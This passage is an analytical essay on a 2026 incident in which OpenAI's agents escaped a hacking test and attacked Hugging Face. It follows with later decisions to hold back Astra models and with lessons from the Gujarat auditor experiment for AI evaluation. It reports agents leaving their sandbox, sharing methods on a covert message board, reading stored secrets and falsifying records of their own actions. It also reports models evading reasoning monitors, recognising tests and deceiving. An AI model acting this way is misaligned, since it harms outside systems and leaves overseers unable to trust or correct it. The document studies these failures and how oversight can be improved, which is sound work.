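A monitoring tool raised the alert on 27 June after detecting a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find open ones. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package store both to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network. On-call staff then advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run. OpenAI has not published their reasons.

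This was a rationalised warning, whatever the reasons, though staff did not yet know that agents had gained administrator control of the package store the evening before. Staff found this out only on 5 July.

OpenAI had isolated the agents to keep them out of the rest of its network, and the responders had just found them using a way in. A port sweep may still have looked like a sign that the test was working, because a hacking test is meant to make models hack.

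Staff also didn't need to understand the agents' behaviour to pause the run. Suppose, with invented figures, that a two-day pause costs $1 million in idle computers and lost research time, and that an escape costs $50 million. On these figures, a pause that would prevent an escape is worthwhile if the chance of one is above 2%, so staff should have continued only if they could put the chance below that.

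That might have been reasonable if hacking tests set off such alerts every day and nothing ever came of them. OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts its staff handled that spring, so outsiders can't tell how unusual this one was. NASA's managers had a similar gap in their evidence when they compared the damaged shuttle flights but left out the undamaged ones.

OpenAI wrote that the on-call staff "advised" that a stop was not required, so someone else may have made the decision. If that person was running the evaluation, someone who wanted the results decided whether to keep collecting them. If the on-call staff made the decision themselves, they settled the question at their own level, as Lawrence Mulloy did with the O-rings.

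The report ends with a table of nearly 70 key technical events, which includes the discovery of 5 July and the alert of 19 July but omits the alert of 27 June and the team's observation in May. In the blog post, OpenAI mentioned the May observation but not the June alert. OpenAI wrote in the report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the blog post it wrote that they "should have", which is a clearer admission of a mistake.

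### The restart of 7 July

Late on 4 July, the agents used the package store so heavily that it went out of service. Responders found signs of a break-in, took the store offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. By the end of 6 July, they had blocked the routes they knew the agents had used, reported the flaw to the store's developer and brought a rebuilt store online. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by six minutes past midnight agents had reached the internet again.

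According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time that the message board existed or see why the agents' communication mattered. Yet responders had identified the board eight days before the July incident. The rebuild cleared it as a side effect, without those leaders' knowledge.

Without that information, the break-in looked mainly like a fault in another company's software. The repair held at first, and three attempts on 6 July to reach the internet through the store failed. The agents later got out through previously unknown flaws. But anyone who knew that agents had been sharing methods for weeks would have had reason to expect them to look for new routes. OpenAI does not say what evidence of safety, if any, staff needed before they could restart the tests.

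Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were responsible until about a week after the intrusion (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

The response on 19 July was also slow. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool.

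OpenAI has since introduced a stricter rule for the most severe alerts from its monitoring of models' reasoning. The rule says staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. A similar rule on 19 July would have required a pause by about 12:33, two hours before agents read the secrets, although staff would first have had to work out which test to pause.

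The rule puts more of the burden of proof on those who want to continue, but its effect depends on which alerts OpenAI counts as severe. On 27 June, staff might have classified a port sweep during a hacking test as minor, or as a false positive because hacking was expected.

### The employees' warnings

Two employees emailed top executives months before the intrusion, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to the Times article excerpted in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives told them the tests needed to move as quickly as possible so the company could release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI introduced no additional security protocols.

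The Times saw messages in which the employees raised their concerns, but the employees are the only source for the claim that nothing changed. It is unclear whether the reporters read the executives' reply or heard about it from the employees.

凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026) gives a longer account of the article in Chinese. It does not date the emails, name the executives who replied or identify the models. The employees may therefore have written before or after the team noticed forbidden internet access in May, and they may have meant different tests.

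According to 凤凰网, staff had raised concerns about the testing for months and had asked whether the software OpenAI used to manage everyday security had vulnerabilities. The two employees said the company ignored such questions or acted too slowly. Employees also said Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many daily security decisions, while Sam Altman was not deeply involved. This doesn't show that Brockman or Stuckey knew about the alert of 27 June.

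Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, responded that the company was committed to security, took any report or concern seriously and had internal channels for staff to report problems. He said OpenAI was improving its security as models became more capable but recognised that it needed to move faster, and that it had slowed some AI development. In 凤凰网's account, he neither disputed nor explained the executives' reply to the two employees.

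The employees' complaint closely matches a gap that OpenAI had acknowledged a month before the article. The company monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour during many of its most advanced training runs and most internal coding work, but not during the evaluations that led to the intrusion.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors during its investigation to better detect the kinds of behaviour involved. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and staff had already had two weeks to act on the alert of 27 June.

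### Was it the schedule?

The executives' reply is direct evidence of strategic pressure, and it resembles employees' accounts of the GPT-4o launch in 2024. But it explains the missing monitors better than it explains the 27 June decision. If executives refused extra monitoring to meet a launch date, on-call staff had less information when the alert came, even if none of them was thinking about the launch.

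No direct evidence shows that the on-call staff felt the same pressure. OpenAI did not intend to release the research model, so pausing its test need not have delayed a product. A pause might have mattered more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran in the same set of evaluations, if OpenAI still needed its results before a launch. The company runs these tests partly to decide which safeguards a model needs before release.

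OpenAI's failure to mention the schedule is weak evidence for or against time pressure. It wrote that the report focused on technical lessons and that it was still reviewing how staff had responded. It also had legal reasons to be careful about admitting any hurry.

### Poor escalation and poor understanding

OpenAI partly blamed the way it "responded to and escalated early warning signs". The evidence for an escalation failure is strong, because two groups of staff had seen signs of the message board before the leaders handling the July incident knew it existed. This resembles the structural secrecy that Diane Vaughan described at NASA.

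Outside researchers also had trouble getting OpenAI to act. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy risks, reported a flaw that could expose a user's private ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI did not act on the report until Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, according to 凤凰网. They responded promptly, and OpenAI fixed the flaw. The delay looks more like the result of a badly run reporting system than of a decision to protect a launch date.

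OpenAI seems to have resisted some warnings even when they reached a senior person. In July, researchers at Hacktron, a security company, told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. OpenAI initially questioned their methods, and Stuckey wrote disparagingly in a shared Slack channel about the lengths they had gone to. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

Some of these problems may predate the pressures of 2026. Staff raised concerns about OpenAI's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

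Poor escalation can't fully explain the decision of 27 June, because the on-call staff knew about the message board and the route into the network but still thought the test could continue. They may not have grasped what this meant. In the blog post, OpenAI wrote that the wider implications were "not yet understood" when it restarted the tests in July. It called the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack, so staff had no precedent.

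Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their models also escaped tests and attacked outside systems, according to 凤凰网. This supports the view that the whole industry underestimated the danger. But these companies were also competing with one another, so the disclosures don't show whether they misunderstood the risk or were too rushed to deal with it.

Poor understanding is a weaker excuse for what happened in May. The team saw agents using the internet although OpenAI had forbidden it, and they could recognise that breach without understanding how agents cooperate. The two employees' emails also show that some staff saw the danger of testing new models without enough monitoring.

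Different explanations probably fit different decisions. Poor escalation best explains why the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board. A failure to understand the signs seems the most likely reason for the advice on 27 June, though there is little evidence for this. Schedule pressure most plausibly explains the missing monitors, if the employees were writing about the same kind of test.

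Schedule pressure can also cause the other two failures. People in a hurry have less time to write up something odd or to question a result that looks familiar. The schedule could therefore have affected on-call staff even if they never mentioned or thought about a deadline.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The messages staff exchanged on 27 June would be a good place to start. If someone objected to a pause because results were due, that would point to the schedule. If staff agreed that the agents were behaving as expected in a hacking test, they probably misunderstood the danger. If they wanted to stop the test but believed the decision belonged to someone else, that would point to unclear authority to stop it.

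Comparing many alerts would be more informative than reading the messages from one day. Suppose staff stopped 30% of runs after serious alerts in quiet months but only 10% in the month before a launch. If the alerts were otherwise similar, the schedule would be the obvious explanation, as it is when drug approvals bunch up before FDA deadlines. Equal rates would suggest that an approaching launch did not affect these decisions, although constant pressure could have lowered both rates.

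The May team's notes could show whether it reported the forbidden internet access, and to whom. Escalation failed if nobody passed on a clear warning, but if the team dismissed the behaviour as harmless, it misunderstood what it had seen. The full emails between the two employees and the executives would show whether the executives had rejected the monitoring that these tests lacked. OpenAI's launch plans for GPT-5.6 Sol would show whether a pause in late June would have delayed its release.

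In September, OpenAI disclosed that new safeguards had failed to stop its latest model from reaching the internet, and that a review had found earlier cases nobody had noticed, according to 凤凰网. It then paused training of its most advanced models. Better escalation would not have helped with the earlier cases, because staff can't report what they haven't detected.

According to Forlini, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their review excluded the decisions of May and June. State investigators may obtain more of the evidence. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that attorneys general in other states have asked it to preserve internal documents.

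## OpenAI holds back its Astra models, 2026

In August 2026, six weeks after its on-call staff advised that a hacking test could continue, OpenAI restricted work on its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra was dangerous. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that this may have been the first slowdown by a leading lab over what its own AI could do. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At the end of that month it held back an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly on alignment tests.

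### What the Critical threshold requires

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. The model could find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Or it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

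At this level OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even for a model it never plans to release. The Hugging Face intrusion had just shown why, since the models involved did their damage during a test.

OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High for hacking. After several days of tests and expert assessments, it concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and announced the restrictions the next day. It was probably able to act this quickly partly because nobody had to prove that Astra had crossed the threshold.

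### What OpenAI stopped and what it added

Some research had already stopped because of the intrusion. OpenAI described the pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

| Work | Why it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use internet tools | The intrusion | Case by case, under new controls |
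| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, including some of Astra's | The intrusion | After two weeks, at a smaller scale |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | OpenAI wanted a safer training environment and more evidence of alignment | 28 August |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security rules | The Critical threshold | Case by case, with a significant number of runs still on hold on 18 August |

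Other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI isolated risky runs from the internet and from one another, so that a single breach would not give a model a way out, and it encrypted Astra's weights. It also expanded its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and they pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators that examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

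After the intrusion, OpenAI had decided to monitor all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. On 7 August, because of the possible Critical rating, it extended this monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

### The evidence for releasing GPT-6 Astra

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The model scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so staff built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. During that test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it also built an attack that escaped from a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

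OpenAI therefore had to show that its safeguards were good enough for a model it knew to be dangerous. Its main evidence compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in tests run mostly with production safeguards switched off. The last three rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking | 59% | 91.5% |
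| Tried to get round a restriction, such as an "access denied" message | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the test's own infrastructure when given extremely hard hacking tasks | 55% | 0% |
| Caused harm such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak in office tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI added a monitor that stops suspicious activity while customers use the model, and it initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes halt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. Customers notice these interruptions, so OpenAI was accepting a commercial cost.

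The system card also contains good reasons for doubt. Astra's written reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than Sol's, and when testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment. In 60 of 499 attempts where the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, the model attacked targets outside its task. In some cases it invented identities to get malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked targets outside its task in 2 of 500 attempts.

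Apollo Research had three days to test Astra. The model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. Apollo therefore did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. It had reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6.

OpenAI argued that good alignment matters more than monitoring, and that Astra's alignment had improved enough to justify the release. But when monitors can see less, it is harder to tell whether a model behaved well because it is aligned or because it recognised the test. OpenAI had restricted Astra in August because it could not rule out a danger, yet it released the model in September although it could not rule out misalignment.

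A company that waited until it could rule out misalignment might never release anything, though, and OpenAI did not rely on alignment alone. Delay also has a downside, because defenders can use Astra to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. The release was defensible on those grounds, but it depended much more on judgment than the August restrictions did. OpenAI wrote that it would not accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways of demonstrating alignment, but it didn't say what the limit was.

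### GPT-6.1 Astra misses the bar

OpenAI paused training again in the week before 28 September, this time for its most advanced models. It had disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

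On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Associated Press called this a delay, while *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company would not release it.

The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Jackson's (2026) summary, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model's alignment results were poor. It resorted to deception more readily than earlier models and was more likely to go beyond what it was asked to do in order to finish a task. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) added that people had expected the model to be much better at working without human help.

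The fault was closely related to that improvement. Jain said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Customers want an agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle, but such an agent may also try to get around a security rule. OpenAI therefore couldn't simply remove the fault and keep the rest, as it might with an isolated bad answer.

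The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's researchers raised the concern, but it did not say who made the decision. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or someone he names decides on releases. The report also did not mention any executive who wanted to release the model anyway, so it is unclear how much pressure the researchers had to overcome.

The Critical threshold alone can't explain the decision, because GPT-6 Astra had crossed the same threshold and was already on sale. The threshold covers hacking ability and sets no limit on deception. A rule OpenAI adopted after the flattery update of 2025 is more relevant, because under it deception and other bad behaviour can block a launch. OpenAI had also begun requiring new Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff could use them widely, though it isn't known whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed those tests.

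The decision was easier than the one OpenAI got wrong in 2025, when the flattery update scored well and its testers felt only a vague unease about it. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the scores supported the researchers' concerns.

### How GPT-6.2 Astra passed

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's summary of the test results, which compared the model with GPT-6 Astra. The new model did about as well on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its reasoning.

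Passing therefore seems to have meant roughly matching the model already on sale. That is a reasonable minimum, since replacing one model with an equally safe one adds little risk. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards, objected that GPT-6 Astra had seemed "pretty misaligned". He also argued that if models are getting better at recognising tests, equal scores mean that safety is getting worse.

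His second argument is stronger, and it also applies to OpenAI's promise about monitoring. Monitoring got worse in some tests between September and November, but OpenAI had named no limit, so outsiders can't tell whether it kept the promise. If OpenAI also published GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on the same tests, outsiders could check whether GPT-6.2 Astra had improved or OpenAI had changed its standard.

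Outside testing led OpenAI to fix a fault in GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, received the model on 26 October. It switched off the separate filters that block dangerous biological requests and found that an early version rarely refused to help evade biosecurity screening. SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later and received updated versions on 6 November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says the corrected model refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so customers may never have been exposed to the fault. SecureBio delivered its final report 18 days after receiving the model, and OpenAI spent part of that time making the fix.

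### Why did the gate hold?

A written threshold best explains the restrictions of 7 August. OpenAI had decided in advance what a Critical model would require, so once it had doubts about Astra, staff did not have to argue about whether to act. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) likewise described the slowdown as required by the framework. The wider monitoring that began that day can also be traced to the threshold.

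The earlier training pause needs another explanation, because it began before OpenAI had any official doubt about Astra's rating. For comparison, Anthropic said in mid-August that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that by 2 September Anthropic had also revealed a temporary pause in some advanced training, amid concern about attacks by rogue agents. Two companies are a small sample, but an incident can seemingly stop training even when a company thinks its written policy does not require a pause.

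An incident can have this effect because the public is watching or because the company has learned something from it. Constantin counted at least three escapes by OpenAI's agents in the three weeks before the August announcement, so OpenAI had reason to fear both another escape and the publicity. TechSpot wondered how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced the slowdown, but the Sanders post it reproduced is dated 10 August, three days after OpenAI announced the restrictions. OpenAI also faced intense scrutiny when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

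The engineering work looks more like learning than public relations, because OpenAI rebuilt research systems that customers never see and accepted a lasting increase in computing costs. Public attention probably still helped safety staff get what they asked for. If so, some of their influence may fade, as some of NASA's reforms did in the years after Challenger.

Calls for an industry-wide slowdown explain less of OpenAI's decision. In the race model, a company can be more cautious if its rivals are cautious too. But OpenAI slowed down in August while Anthropic, its closest rival, was saying it did not need to pause. By late September, Sam Altman and other industry leaders were calling for a slowdown. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI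 details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

These calls came from OpenAI's own leaders, so they are better evidence of what the leaders believed than of outside pressure on them. The calls may still have made it embarrassing to release a model that had just failed its alignment tests. Pachocki also argued for going faster in his essay, writing that the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly was the need to build defences.

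The low commercial cost of the delay probably mattered a lot for GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for only 25 days, and two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, had come out the week before. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that the company published a system card for another new model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra the same day. Customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for a better Astra, depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1.

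A company needs less evidence of danger to hold back a model when a safe successor is close. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a better model brings in an extra $20 million a week, and that a serious incident caused by a deceptive model would cost the company $2 billion. If a safe successor is six weeks away, waiting costs $120 million, which is worthwhile financially if the chance of an incident is above 6%. If the successor is a year away, waiting costs about $1 billion and the chance has to be above 52%, so the same test results could lead the company to wait in the first case but release the model in the second.

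OpenAI may not have known in September that GPT-6.2 Astra would be ready so soon, particularly as it had just paused training. But testers had the new model about a month later, so either the pause was short or OpenAI had already done much of the training. Having little to lose explains OpenAI's August decision less well, because it was then delaying its most important new product and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", though that delay also lasted less than a month.

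Each explanation covers part of what happened. The incidents led OpenAI to pause training, and because of the threshold, its doubts about Astra led to restrictions within a day. Poor test results gave it a reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra when a delay would do the company little harm and releasing the model would have looked reckless. OpenAI has not yet had to hold a model back for many months while a rival was ahead and nobody outside was paying attention.

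### The staff who still expect profit to win

Two months after OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic still doubted that caution would last. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Researchers and other employees who understood the possible consequences of release said they feared executives would choose profit over safety. Several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

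An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and pointed to a recent model whose early training it had delayed to improve security.

The employees were making a prediction, and Mills did not report how many of the sources shared it. The models were still unreleased, which also counts in the companies' favour. But the employees knew more about those models than outsiders did, and their fear is consistent with what happened to GPT-6.1 Astra. Executives who listened to researchers when the delay was a few weeks might not if it were a year. Both companies had been preparing to sell shares to the public in August, and Anthropic had done so by the time of the report. New shareholders may make a long delay harder to defend.

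OpenAI's reply was also weaker than it could have been, because it said only that requirements "could" slow a release, without specifying who decides whether they do. Jackson thought OpenAI deserved credit for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra but argued that a private company should not be making such decisions. Pachocki, at OpenAI, had come to a similar view and wanted the companies' safety frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them.

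Some of the people Mills spoke to were debating whether to stop releasing the most advanced models and use them only inside the companies. That would remove the pressure of a launch date, but release reviews would no longer apply to those models. Anthropic's spokesperson made the same objection, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

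## The Gujarat audit experiment

Jakub Pachocki wanted outside auditors to help enforce AI companies' safety frameworks, but an outside auditor can still depend on the company it audits. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this dependence can distort an audit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed the terms on which pollution auditors worked at about half of 473 industrial plants, then compared the auditors' reports with independent measurements.

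### The ordinary system

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court introduced yearly audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors had to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and send a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

Plants could always switch to a more lenient audit firm, even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper one cost about $800 at a textile plant, the most common type in the experiment. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

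The regulator thought the audits useless and barely reviewed them. But it acted on its own inspections, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off electricity or water at about one plant in ten, so plants had good reason to want a favourable report.

### Four changes and their results

With the regulator's cooperation, the researchers randomly chose plants for a reformed system, which covered 233 plants in 2009 and 2010. The other 240 kept the old one. The reform had four parts:

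- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough for a proper audit and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, typically within two weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

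Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of the ordinary plants without warning the auditors. The table combines the paper's estimates for all pollutants.

| Readings within the legal limit | Ordinary plants | Reformed plants |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 29 | 5 |

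The reform therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Under the old system, auditors tended to report figures just under the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements. A reading in that range showed the plant as compliant without looking suspiciously low.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a reformed plant than at an ordinary one, so the reform had not simply replaced dishonest auditors with honest ones. A good reputation is therefore not enough reason to trust an AI evaluator, because the terms it works under matter too.

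Pollution at the reformed plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the readings vary. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate also depends heavily on a few very dirty plants, and it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This matches how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants cut pollution where an honest report was most likely to bring severe penalties. An honest evaluation of an AI model may likewise change little unless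 a bad result has consequences for the company.

### What the design can and cannot separate

Plants were randomly assigned to the reformed system, so the experiment gives strong evidence that the whole package worked. But every reformed plant had an assigned auditor, a fixed audit fee paid from the pool and repeat measurements, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The fee was also nearly twice the usual price, so the results don't show that changing who pays would be enough on its own.

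Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take money from the plant. If plants chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would attract business even if some of their work were checked. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of the work.

The experiment also provides separate but weaker evidence on paying auditors for accuracy. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary plants, after falling through the previous year. The timing suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate. But the researchers introduced it at all the reformed plants at once, so something else that changed at the start of that year could have contributed.

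Extra income alone probably doesn't explain the results either. If it had made auditors more careful in general, audit firms that worked under both systems should have reported equally honestly at both kinds of plant.

The experiment lasted only two years, and plants might eventually find ways to influence the people who repeat the measurements. Under both systems, the law specified what auditors had to measure, and their reports went to the regulator. The experiment did not vary either condition, and both matter a great deal in AI because a company can decide what evaluators see and what they may publish.

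### The terms of the METR and Redwood investigation

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion is a good test case because the investigators disclosed their terms. Two METR staff members and one researcher from Redwood Research produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

| Decision | Ordinary Gujarat audit | Reformed Gujarat audit | Investigation at OpenAI |
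|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | OpenAI |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | METR, though OpenAI gave free use of its models |
| Who sets the scope | The law | The law | OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions with METR |
| Who receives the findings | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | OpenAI, then the public after OpenAI's redactions |
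| Who checks the work | The regulator, as a formality | Engineering colleges | OpenAI repeated one calculation |

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The plan was for two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they raised questions about the data.

OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later, which may be why Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave only the shorter period. The 27 June decision to let the hacking test continue fell within the official dates, but the seven agreed questions concerned the models and the test, not OpenAI's staff. The terms also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs.

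The investigators could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers had lost access to it too. The investigators could ask for records but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

The investigators initially had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected. On 3 August they proposed a broader set but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gap, and OpenAI chose that option to save time. METR then traced a sample of the agents' messages and estimated that the transcripts covered only a minority of the attack. OpenAI repeated the calculation with a larger sample and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%. It supplied about 1,200 transcripts for the third visit, some of which the investigators already had.

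The larger set changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified some records of their own actions. OpenAI deserves credit for reopening the investigation, but the public report would have omitted the falsification if the company had kept to the original two days.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private report contained more than 100. The investigators could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed explanation, and they reported that it had not. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

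In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) praised the choice of investigators but objected that OpenAI "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued that the report "cannot be called an independent report in any sense".

The commenter's verdict seems too harsh. The investigators described the limits of their evidence in detail, and their findings embarrassed OpenAI. But they acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry had affected their judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. A Gujarat auditor who feared losing a client faced a similar pressure, although METR was not protecting a fee.

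Redaction rights also matter more in an investigation like this than in an ordinary evaluation. When METR tested models from four companies for its first Frontier Risk Report, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR said they had no editorial control. In the Hugging Face case, almost all the evidence was non-public, so OpenAI's right to redact covered most of what the investigators knew.

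### Applying the Gujarat changes to AI

METR has already dealt with much of the payment problem. It is funded mainly by donations, and it takes no funding from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept free use of their models, which was worth about $400,000 in this investigation. METR doesn't keep this as profit, but it would have struggled to read so many records in six days without the free use.

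Access is the bigger weakness, because a company that can't threaten to stop paying an evaluator can still decline to invite it back. A reform modelled on Gujarat's would have someone other than the company assign the evaluator, and would bar the company from dismissing it for an unwelcome report. A commercial evaluator could receive a fixed fee from a pool that all the companies pay into.

Repeat measurements would also carry over fairly well to AI testing. A second team could rerun a random sample of the tests on the version customers actually use, without telling the company when. This would catch an evaluator's mistakes and show whether the model had changed since the original tests. Not letting the company choose its auditor would also reduce the kind of career pressure Boeing's reviewers faced.

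### Proposals for auditing AI companies

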